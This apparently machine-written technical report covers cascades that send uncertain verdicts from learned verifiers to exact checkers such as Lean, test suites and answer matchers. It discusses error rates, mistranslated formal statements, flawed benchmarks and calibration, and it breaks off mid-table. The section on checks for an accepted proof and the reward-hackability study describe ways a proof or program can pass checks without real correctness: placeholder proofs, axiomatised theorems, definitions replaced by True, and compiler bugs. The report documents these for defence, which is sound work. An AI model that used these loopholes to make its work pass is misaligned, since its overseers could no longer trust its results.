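# Sending uncertain verdicts from learned verifiers to exact checkers in mathematics and code

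## Learned verifiers, exact checkers and why they are combined

Language models write mathematical solutions and computer programs far faster than people can check them. Users often sample many candidates for one problem and keep the best, which makes checking a large part of the computation. A *learned verifier* is a trained model that estimates whether an answer, a proof step or a program is correct. It takes little computation, but it can accept wrong work or reject correct work. An *exact checker* is a procedure whose verdict follows fixed rules, such as a proof assistant or a run of a program against tests. It is more reliable but slower, and it often returns no verdict. A *cascade* combines the two, so that one checker decides the cases it can and passes the rest to the other. To *escalate* a case is to pass it from the learned verifier to the exact checker, or to a human expert where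 no mechanical check exists.

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared the speed and accuracy of the two kinds of checker, each used alone. On CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, 64 processor cores ran the full test suites on 2.95 programs per second, while a small learned verifier on one graphics processor scored 52.49 programs per second. At those rates, the 128 candidates sampled for each problem take about 43 seconds to test and under 3 seconds to score. But the candidate that the learned verifier ranked highest out of 64 was correct only 5.33% of the time, compared with 20.69% for selection by the test suites.

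### One answer and one program

Suppose a model samples three solutions to the problem of finding x when 3/2 divided by 3 equals x/10. In the first, it reduces the left side to 1/2 and concludes that x is 5. In the second, it misreads the left side as 3 divided by 2/3 and gets 45. In the third, it gets 5 after a line of algebra that skips most of the steps. The learned verifier scores the solutions 0.96, 0.03 and 0.55, and the operator has chosen to accept scores above 0.9 and reject those below 0.1. The system therefore accepts the first solution, rejects the second and sends the third to Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in its own formal language.

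Lean only checks statements written in its formal language, so a model first translates the claim from English into a Lean statement, a step called *autoformalization*. A prover model then searches for a proof of the statement or its negation. The claim is judged true if Lean accepts a proof of the statement, and false if Lean accepts a proof of the negation. If the search finds neither, the result is an *inconclusive verdict*. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that checks single steps of a solution this way, but the reasoning model chooses which steps to send, without a learned verifier's score.

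A theorem can be true even when a proof of it fails, as this same small problem shows. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a machine-written Lean proof that x is 5. The theorem is true, but Lean rejects the proof because one command tries to rewrite an expression that Lean cannot find in the hypothesis.

The program goes through fewer steps. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and one candidate program sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry. It looks right, and a learned verifier might give it a score of 0.6. The cascade then sends it to a test run, where it returns 5 instead of 3 for the list 5, 5, 3. One failed test is enough to reject it. If it had passed every test, the cascade would have accepted it on the basis of those tests alone.

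The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, working on character recognition, analysed a *reject option* in 1957 and again in 1970, in which the classifier withholds its label whenever the chance of error exceeds the penalty for withholding relative to the penalty for an error. (Chow's "reject" corresponds to "escalate" in this report, where rejecting an output means judging it incorrect.) Later research on *learning to defer* gave the withheld cases to a human expert and trained the model to account for that expert's strengths. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used the idea to save money by sending each query to a cheap language model first, and to a more expensive one only if a scoring model rated the first answer unreliable. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied the same approach to language models that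 judge other models' outputs, and added a statistical guarantee of agreement with human annotators. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) treats pairing a learned verifier with a stronger check as learning to defer. Its formulation assumes that the stronger check always returns an answer, but a proof search sometimes doesn't.

### The learned verifiers

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a finished solution or program and needs only pass/fail labels for training. Orlanski and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of programs for the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, to score the correct one higher. Scoring takes a single pass through the network, so the compute required depends on the length of the program, not on the number of tests.

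A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so it can show where an argument goes wrong. Good training labels are hard to obtain because people must mark individual steps, or an automatic procedure must infer from the final answer which steps were sound. Ospanov and colleagues note that this inference introduces noise. A PRM can also take more compute to run than an outcome reward model (ORM). In their analysis, for K candidate solutions of N tokens each, compute grows as KN² for an ORM and as TKN² for a PRM that checks T steps, so checking twenty steps could take up to twenty times the compute. This estimate is pessimistic for a solution that is already complete, since some PRMs read the whole text once and return a score at the end of every step.

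A *model judge* is a language model prompted or trained to assess whether an output is correct. It needs no special training, and its price varies more than that of any other learned verifier. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a study of machine-written proofs, reports that Qwen3-235B graded one set of proofs for $3.79 with 81.8% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same set for $135.47 with 85.4% accuracy. The margins of error, about four points each, overlap. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found much the same with newer models. On 200 graded proofs, two of three cheap judges were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a price 4 to 100 times lower. However, those judges were given a correct proof and a marking scheme, neither of which is available for an unsolved problem.

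The categories overlap in practice. One of the verifiers that Milikic and colleagues trained is a language model that reads a Lean proof and outputs "true" or "false". The probability of "true" serves as the score, so the verifier is built like a model judge but used as an ORM.

### Where escalated cases go

Lean's verdicts rest on its *kernel*, a small program that, according to The Lean Language Reference, only checks proof terms, the fully spelled-out form of a proof. Users write proofs with *tactics*, commands that automate parts of the reasoning. Each tactic has to produce a term for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic can fail to find a proof but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean keeps the kernel small and separate to make the system easier to trust, as *What is the kernel?* explains. A contributor to a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the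 Lean community's forum, put the kernel's size at a couple of thousand lines of C++ and added that other kernels can recheck the same proof. Acceptance means that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. It does not show that the formal statement says what its author meant, as The Lean Language Reference stresses in *Validating a Lean Proof*.

A test run executes the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. The time this takes depends on the number of tests and how long each one runs. Human review is the most flexible option and often the only one for a long proof in ordinary language. In the FirstProof challenge, expert referees graded machine-written solutions to ten problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of the competing systems and reports that its model calls cost about $350 per problem, excluding the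 referees' time. Human graders are not exact in the way a kernel is. Those in *The Open Proof Corpus* were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error.

The Lean timings in the table below come from *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026). The rows come from different machines and workloads, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

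| Checker | Rough cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ORM, 500 million parameters | 0.02 s per program, one GPU | Orlanski and colleagues |
| True/false classifier, 8 billion parameters | 0.20 s per Lean proof, one GPU | Milikic and colleagues |
| Model judge | $3.79 to $135.47 for the same set of proofs | *The Open Proof Corpus* |
| Full test suite, CodeContests | 0.34 s per program, 64 cores | Orlanski and colleagues |
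| Lean, ordinary compilation | 1.05 s per proof (median) | Xin and colleagues |
| Lean, strictest checker (Comparator) | 95.7 s per proof (median) | Xin and colleagues |
| Human expert | cost listed as not available | *The Open Proof Corpus* |

An ordinary Lean check is only about five times slower than the classifier that predicts its result, which is a weak reason to use a cascade. The reason is stronger when slow proofs are included. When Milikic and colleagues trained a prover, 64 Lean workers needed about 420 seconds to score a batch of 1,024 proofs, roughly 40% of the training step, and the slowest checks appeared to determine how long the batch took. Strict checking and human work add more time, as do the translation and proof search needed before Lean can check an answer written in English.

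### Counting the errors

Each case is either correct or incorrect, and a verifier that must decide will either accept or reject it, which gives four counts. The table gives these counts for an evaluator that Milikic and colleagues tested on 68,932 Lean proofs whose true verdicts they knew. They call it a cascade too, but it chains two learned models and contains no exact checker. The counts are calculated from their published rates and rounded to the nearest hundred.

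| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (Lean accepts) | 27,400 | 700 | 28,100 |
| Incorrect (Lean rejects) | 7,700 | 33,100 | 40,800 |

The *false acceptance rate*, called the type-I error in some papers, is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, here 7,700 out of 40,800, or about 19%. The *false rejection rate*, or type-II error, is the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects, here about 2.6%. A stricter cut-off lowers the first rate but raises the second. When the team raised the passing score for the first of the two models from 0.5 to 0.82, the false acceptance rate fell to about 15% and the false rejection rate rose to 6.3%.

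The chance that an accepted proof is wrong is separate from both error rates. Here it is 22%, or 7,700 of the 35,100 proofs in the "accepts" column. This chance depends heavily on what share of the candidates were correct. In the benchmark for ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems, only 9% of the proofs were valid. If the same two error rates held there, about two thirds of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

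Escalation adds a third column and a new measure, the *escalation rate*, which is the share of all cases sent to the exact checker. Kiyani and colleagues define a false acceptance as an incorrect output accepted without the strong check. To get the rate, they divide the number of false acceptances by the number of all incorrect outputs, including escalated ones. Escalating everything would therefore bring both error rates to zero, but the exact checker would have to run on every case.

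*Soundness* means that whatever a checker accepts is correct relative to a stated specification. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which a checker, or the whole cascade, returns a verdict. Improving one can reduce the other. Comparator, the strictest Lean checker that Xin and colleagues timed, reached a verdict on 93.8% of 1,000 requests within ten minutes each, while their own less strict tool reached a verdict on all 1,000. The two tools agreed wherever both gave a verdict, so on these ordinary requests the extra strictness reduced coverage without catching any additional errors. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately craft an invalid proof that only the stricter tools would catch.

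### Which checker goes first

Published systems join learned and exact checks in different orders, and the order determines which cases get an exact verdict.

When the learned verifier runs first, the exact checker receives the cases with uncertain, mid-range scores. Kiyani and colleagues tried this on small Sudoku puzzles, with a language model proposing one digit at a time. Checking every proposal with the exact checker solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 exact checks per puzzle. Sending it only the uncertain proposals solved 43.1% with 2.87 exact checks per puzzle, and using the learned verifier alone solved 33.6%. A learned verifier can also rank candidates for the exact checker, which then makes every decision to accept. In a replay of recorded ProofNet attempts, Milikic and colleagues allowed Lean one check per group of attempts at a problem. Learned ranking found a valid proof in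 57.2% of the groups that contained one, compared with 47.9% for a random choice.

Orlanski and colleagues reverse the order by first running a quick exact check on every program, such as the first ten tests of the suite, and then ranking the survivors with the ORM. This works because one failed test is enough to prove a program incorrect, although passing all ten does not prove it correct. On CodeContests, the ten tests removed 90% to 97% of candidates, and the share of problems on which the larger ORM's top choice was correct rose from 6.34% to 18.06%. Most of that gain came from the tests, since picking the most common surviving program without the ORM gave 17.12%. The routing does not use uncertainty, and because the ORM makes the final selection, it can still choose an incorrect program.

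In the hybrid system of Milikic and colleagues, Lean and a learned evaluator start checking the same batch of 1,024 proofs at the same time. When the learned evaluator finishes, after about 90 seconds, the system keeps the verdicts Lean has returned, which cover about 43% of the batch. It cancels the remaining checks and uses the learned evaluator's predictions for those proofs. Whether a proof gets an exact verdict therefore depends on how quickly Lean can check it, not on how uncertain the learned evaluator is about it.

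## What an exact check settles and what it leaves open

An exact verdict is only as reliable as the statement, tests or reference answer it is based on. The table below covers proof assistants, test suites and *rule-based answer matchers*, which are common in benchmarks and training. These matchers extract the final answer from a solution and compare it with a reference answer. The table also includes human experts because they often decide escalated cases, though they follow no fixed rules. In the table, silence means an inconclusive verdict.

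| Checker | Acceptance implies | Rejection implies | Silence implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use | This proof fails; only a proof of the negation refutes the statement | Nobody found a proof in the time allowed, or the library lacks the concepts needed to state the claim |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on these tests | At least one result differed; the program is wrong if that test is right | The run crashed or stalled, because of either the program or the test environment |
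| Rule-based answer matcher | The final answer agrees with the reference under the matcher's rules; the reasoning remains unchecked | The two did not match, perhaps only in formatting | The matcher could not read the answer |
| Human expert | A competent reader found no error | The reader found an apparent error, which others can examine | The reader could not decide or had no time |

### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

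In the earlier example, 3/2 divided by 3 equals x/10, and the correct answer is 5. Suppose a solution gives 7, and a model translates this claim into Lean as `3 / 2 / 3 = 7 / 10`. The line compiles and looks like a faithful translation. But Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) unless the file specifies another type, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder. So 3 / 2 is 1, 1 / 3 is 0, and 7 / 10 is also 0. Since both sides equal 0, Lean accepts a one-line proof, and the cascade accepts the wrong answer. Any whole number from 0 to 9 would pass. If the translation specifies rational numbers, the two sides become 1/2 and 7/10, and Lean accepts a proof that they are not equal.

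The same mistake can make the cascade reject the right answer. If the answer is translated as the claim that every natural number x satisfying the equation equals 5, then x = 0 is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a proof that the claim is false.

Published collections of Lean problems contain many such hazards. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checks flagged 796 subtractions of natural numbers, where 2 − 3 gives 0, and 538 integer divisions. Most flags only mark a place that needs a second look, but 398 findings came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. A prover can "solve" a problem with contradictory hypotheses without doing the intended mathematics, because any conclusion follows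 from them.

Other mistranslations are unrelated to Lean's arithmetic. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who needs at least 550 donuts, which are sold by the dozen for $7.49. The correct minimum is $344.54. One translation model charged $7.49 per donut, which makes the minimum $4,134.48. Its output also contained a type error, so it did not compile. Fixing only the type error would leave a false statement, and a cascade that relied on it would reject the correct price.

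A mistranslation can also go unnoticed until someone tries to prove the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe such a case in Problem 124 from the database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and the mistake was noticed only when Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it.

### How often translations miss the meaning

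Specialists make these errors too. *ReForm* (2025) reports that expert annotators found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet. Reviewers judged 86.1% of the paper's machine translations of miniF2F and 69.4% of those of ProofNet correct, so the model did about as well as the people who wrote the benchmarks.

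Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how many machine translations compile but have the wrong meaning. They asked eight systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two model judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The share that compiled exceeded the acceptable share by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the system. The gap was largest for an agent that ran on GPT-5.2 and could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 (27%) of the agent's 198 compiled translations differed in meaning from the textbook statements.

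The error messages seem to be part of the cause. When the team switched the agent's tools on and off, Lean's feedback accounted for most of the gain in compilation, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled failed the faithfulness test. A model that keeps rewriting a statement until it compiles may remove the condition that caused the errors. A cascade that repairs translations this way therefore needs to check their meaning again after the last repair.

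Newer models do much better on the same textbook material. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced acceptable translations of 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 in one attempt. An automated review then attributed only 4 of the two models' 54 rejected translations to real errors. That result deserves less weight than the human-confirmed one, because Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers and the review did not check the accepted translations for errors.

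Results on harder mathematics are far worse. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 178 postgraduate to research-level theorems and required both a formal statement and its proof. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with added Lean tools, produced a file that compiled for 61.8% of the theorems, but the file compiled and stated the intended theorem for only 11.2%. More than four fifths of the proofs that Lean accepted therefore proved something other than the intended theorem. The benchmark is harder than the textbook test, sets a different task and used an older model than Opus 5.5, so the two results don't conflict. But a low error rate on short textbook statements gives little assurance about research-level ones.

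Han and colleagues used Lean to check whether generated statements had the intended meaning. For each intended theorem T, they prepared simpler statements, called *shadows*, which follow from T and together imply it. A generated statement passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it, which makes it logically equivalent to T. For example, if T says that A implies both B and C, the shadows can be "A implies B" and "A implies C", and a generated statement that omits C fails because it does not imply the second shadow. The method agreed with expert judgments on 98.8% of outputs, compared with 17.8% for treating every compiled file as correct. But it needs a trusted formal version of T, so it suits benchmarks better than new problems.

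### Checks on an accepted proof

A file that compiles may not even contain a genuine proof of its own formal statement. Four defensive checks address this:

- No placeholder proofs. The commands `sorry` and `admit` stand in for a missing proof, and a file that contains them still compiles, with a warning. The last stage of the prover that Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), in *Ax-Prover*, describe accepts a file only if it has no errors and neither command. The search has to include auxiliary definitions, because *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that a `sorry` inside one can pass a check that looks only at declarations. *Sage* (2026) removes comments and quoted text before counting placeholders, which avoids false alarms.
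- Permitted axioms only. A file can declare the desired theorem as an axiom, after which any proof can cite it. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a proof depends on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also advise against `native_decide`, a command that extends trust from the small kernel to the whole compiler. Known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements.
- Statement unchanged. The cascade should compare the theorem in the finished file with the version it sent to the prover, including every definition the theorem uses. A file that defines "congruent number" as simply `True` compiles, as *Beyond Correctness* points out, but its theorems say nothing about congruent numbers.
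- Independent re-check. A separate process should compile the finished file again in a current version of Lean. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` command could make Lean report success for a theorem that had not passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

A proof can pass all four checks and still prove an unfaithful statement. Language models can help find such statements, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of mismatch in 92 problems, it caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. That is accurate enough to select statements for an expert to review, but not to replace the expert. For *MathAdv* (2026), Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues checked every statement with the compiler, a second language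 model and two human experts. This takes a lot of work, but a cascade that samples many proofs of one theorem needs only one such review, because every attempt uses the same approved statement.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The earlier programming task asked for the second-largest distinct number in a list. Suppose the test author overlooked the word "distinct" and gave 5 as the expected output for the list 5, 5, 3. The faulty program would pass this test, and a correct program, which returns 3, would fail it.

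Flawed tests are common even in benchmarks that experts have reviewed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three experts independently reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them.

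In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function, `get_annotation`, whose name was not in the description, so a program that solved the problem but used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour not specified in the description. One task described a single bug in a number theory function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

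The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where bad tests are likely to be concentrated. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark, and the share with bad tests could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The figure is still useful for a cascade because it gives a reason to inspect a test suite that a capable model repeatedly fails.

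OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter selected 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers in a separate review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, so it need not contradict OpenAI's estimate.

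### Tests that admit wrong programs

OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro includes both tests that reject correct work and tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete program passes. The engineers chose low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. This was the largest difference OpenAI found between the two reviews. Missing tests may be harder to notice than a test that requires the wrong behavior.

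Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often tests accepted wrong program changes. The study examined 873 changes that had passed their tests and been used to train a coding model, and ran each one alongside the reference fix on additional inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently on an input that the task description covered. Many of these differences were harmless, such as the order of the output, and a model judge classified 6.9% of all the changes as wrong. Other model reviews put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person labelled the cases.

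Adding tests can reduce wrong acceptances, but the new tests may be wrong. In the same study, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to close gaps failed on the reference fix. Running each new test on a trusted solution first would expose such failures. But a cascade usually has no trusted solution for a new task, so failing a machine-written test is weak evidence that a program is wrong.

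### Rule-based answer matchers

Answer matchers make errors on simple inputs, even though comparing two short expressions seems like the easiest kind of check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, notes that such checks are widely assumed to be hard to game.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four matcher configurations without needing anyone to judge the answers. The test rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection must be an error. It produced 307,420 verdicts, including some on answers deliberately altered to be wrong. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two of them, which were different settings of the Math-Verify library, disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers.

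In Math-Verify's default setting for LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrongful rejections. For example, the matcher accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Real model outputs may contain such variations more or less often than the test set did, so these figures are not error rates for real outputs. Still, a cascade should probably clean up the formatting before it treats a mismatch as a wrong answer.

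One matcher also accepted wrong answers because it compared numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, ignoring differences of up to one part in ten thousand. That is reasonable for rounded decimals but not for whole numbers. If the correct answer is 10,000, the matcher accepts 10,001, which differs by exactly one part in ten thousand. In the tests, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. The average error rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold and would change with a different mix of large and small answers.

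The same matcher could not process 12.7% of the equivalent answers, so it returned no verdict on them, and it accepted the rest. Xin therefore reports coverage separately from accuracy. If a matcher crashes on every wrong answer, counting each crash as a rejection gives it a false acceptance rate of zero, even though it judged none of them.

### Why a failed search refutes nothing

A proof assistant can fail to produce a proof for several reasons, most of which don't indicate whether the claim is true. In *MathAdv*, 23 of the 321 problems had no Lean statement because the library lacked the necessary concepts, so a proof search could not begin. A search can also miss a proof that exists. Zhang and colleagues looked for proofs of equivalence between pairs of translations that their criterion had accepted as faithful to the same textbook statement, and 70 of the 183 pairs remained unresolved.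 The formal statement may also be impossible to prove because the problem itself is faulty. For example, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some competition problems were missing hypotheses.

How much a failed search should lower confidence depends on how often the prover succeeds on true statements. Let p be the probability that the statement is true before the search, and s the prover's success rate on true statements of that kind. If Lean accepts no proof of a false statement, the probability that the statement is true after a failed search is

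p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Ammanamanchi and colleagues provide a rough value for s. They gave two provers 20 statements with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. If all 20 corrected statements were provable, s was 0.15 for the better prover. A failed search by that prover would then lower a claim's probability only from 50% to 46%. If a prover succeeded on 90% of comparable true statements, its failure would lower the probability to 9%, which would be substantial evidence against the claim but not a refutation. Even a proof of the negation refutes the original claim only if the translation is faithful.

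A single failed test can refute a program if the test is correct, and a person can check that by comparing the test's input and expected output with the task description. A failed proof search provides nothing similar to check, so a cascade that records it as a rejection will count true claims as errors.

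## Getting a confidence score that can decide what to escalate

The cascade in the opening example accepted solutions scoring above 0.9, rejected those below 0.1 and escalated the rest. Fixed cut-offs like these work only if a score of 0.9 means roughly the same thing for every problem and solution. Learned verifiers produce scores in several ways, and most of those scores don't have a fixed meaning until someone has tested them.

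### Four ways to obtain a score

Before a language model answers "true" or "false", it assigns a probability to every word it could output. Suppose it gives 0.66 to "true" and 0.22 to "false" and spreads the rest over other words. Dividing 0.66 by 0.88, the total for the two verdicts, gives a normalized score of 0.75. Many judges, including those tested in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), write out their reasoning before the verdict. The verdict then follows from the reasoning, so its probability can be close to 1 even if a second attempt would reason differently and reach the opposite verdict.

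Repeated verdicts capture that variation. If the judge runs eight times and answers "correct" six times, the score is again 0.75. This takes eight times as much compute, and the score can take only nine values. Some runs end without a readable verdict, which Zhou and colleagues count as half a vote. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers for code and found that repeating the verdict improved accuracy only modestly. Jung and colleagues vary the prompt as well, so that each run imitates a different human annotator.

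Agreement among sampled answers can serve as a confidence score without a separate verifier. If the generator attempts a problem 20 times and 14 attempts give the same answer, that answer scores 0.7. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so *Functional Entropy* (2026) instead looks at whether sampled programs are functionally equivalent. Both methods rely on wrong answers differing from one another, so a mistake that the generator makes in most attempts will get a high score.

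*TrajSelector* (2025) describes a PRM in which a small network reads the generator's internal state at the last token of each step and outputs the probability that the step is right. A separate rule combines these probabilities into one score for the whole solution.

Some verifiers are trained only to compare candidates, so a single score from one of them has no fixed meaning. The ORM of Orlanski and colleagues, which was trained on pairs of programs, is an example. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) rescaled the scores of code reward models using the highest and lowest score for each problem, so the best-ranked program always gets the top score. This did no harm in the paper's benchmark, where every problem came with a correct program, but a cascade that used such scores would accept one program for every problem, even if all the candidates were wrong.

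### Combining step scores

Suppose a PRM scores each of ten steps 0.97. A cascade that uses the minimum step score gets 0.97 and accepts the solution. One that uses the product gets 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, and escalates it. The table adds three other rules for combining step scores and a second solution, in which nine steps score 0.99 and one early step scores 0.30.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.97 | Nine at 0.99, one early step at 0.30 | What the rule assumes |
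|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.74, escalate | 0.27, escalate | Each score is the chance that the step is correct, given that all earlier steps are |
| Minimum | 0.97, accept | 0.30, escalate | The other steps add no risk beyond that of the weakest one |
| Last step | 0.97, accept | 0.99, accept | The last score already reflects the whole solution |
| Average | 0.97, accept | 0.92, accept | Good steps can make up for a bad one |
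| Geometric mean | 0.97, accept | 0.88, escalate | Typical step quality matters, and length does not |

Averaging the step scores is hard to defend for a proof, because one false step can ruin the argument. The choice between the product and the minimum depends on whether errors tend to occur together. If each of ten steps has a 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct can be anywhere from 70%, if no two steps ever fail in the same solution, to 97%, if they always fail together. The product gives 74%, which is right if errors are independent, and the minimum gives 97%, the most optimistic value.

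The last-step rule suits PRMs trained on labels from *Monte Carlo estimation*, where a model completes a partial solution many times and the label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Each score then estimates the chance of success from that point on, so multiplying the scores counts the same risks repeatedly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last score worked much better than the product or the minimum for these PRMs. The trend reversed for PRMs trained on human or model-judge labels.

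The product also penalizes length, a bias that *StrictPRMBench* (2026) describes as well established in sequence scoring. If every step scores 0.97, a solution drops below 0.9 at its fourth step, and one with 76 steps scores below 0.1, so the cascade would reject it even though no step is doubtful. Writing the same argument in more steps would lower its score. The geometric mean removes this effect. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), a study of PRMs that also read images, it was the best or nearly the best of five rules for choosing among eight solutions. But that choice depends only on the order of the scores, and a geometric mean of 0.97 does not mean the solution has a 97% chance of being correct.

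Following earlier papers, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the lowest step score for PRMs that give other numerical scores. A cut-off that suits one of these PRMs may therefore be wrong for another, and the only way to check is to count how often solutions with a given combined score are correct.

### Calibration and sharpness

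That count is a test of calibration. Let W be the verifier's score, and let G be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The verifier is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr(G = 1 | W = p) = p.

Kiyani and colleagues let the strong checker's verdict define G. If that checker is a flawed test suite, a verifier can therefore be calibrated to the suite's verdicts without being calibrated to actual correctness.

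*Beyond Confidence* (2026) notes that in a limited set of cases, few or none will have exactly the score p. The usual test therefore groups similar scores into bins. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 solutions whose true verdicts are known.

| Score range | Solutions | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 300 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
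| 0.5 to 0.9 | 250 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Above 0.9 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here it is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.11, or about 0.09. For a cascade, the last row matters more than the average because nobody checks those 300 solutions again. Based on their scores, we would expect 12 wrong answers, but 45 are wrong. The margin of error on the 85% is about 4 percentage points with 300 solutions, and would be about 13 with 30.

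A low ECE does not make a verifier useful. In the example, 449 of the 1,000 solutions are correct. A verifier that scored every solution 0.449, the base rate, would have an ECE of zero, but the cascade would have to escalate all 1,000. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that a verifier can do well on measures based on bins by behaving this way. They also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. The base-rate verifier's Brier score would be 0.25, while a calibrated verifier that only gave scores of 0.02 and 0.98 would get 0.02.

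The second verifier is better because it is sharp, meaning that its scores lie near 0 or 1. Kiyani and colleagues derive what sharpness is worth. Let one exact check cost 1, and let a and b be the penalties for accepting an incorrect output and rejecting a correct one. With a calibrated verifier, the lowest possible average cost per output is

E[min{1, a(1 − W), bW}].

The three terms are the expected losses from escalating, accepting and rejecting. If both penalties are 10, accepting has the lowest expected loss for scores above 0.9, and rejecting has the lowest for scores below 0.1, as in the opening example. If a verifier always gives 0.5, every output is escalated, and the expected loss is one exact check per output. If it gives only 0.02 and 0.98, the expected loss is 0.2 per output, all from the remaining errors because the cascade escalates nothing.

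### Tests of PRMs

Park and colleagues tested whether PRM scores match the chance of success. They had a generator continue each partial solution several times and compared the PRM's score with the share of continuations that ended correctly. The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the six generators had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is harder. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) repeated the test with the same PRM and generators but a different correction method. The table gives the range of ECE across the six generators.

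| Study | MATH500, raw | MATH500, corrected | AIME, raw | AIME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
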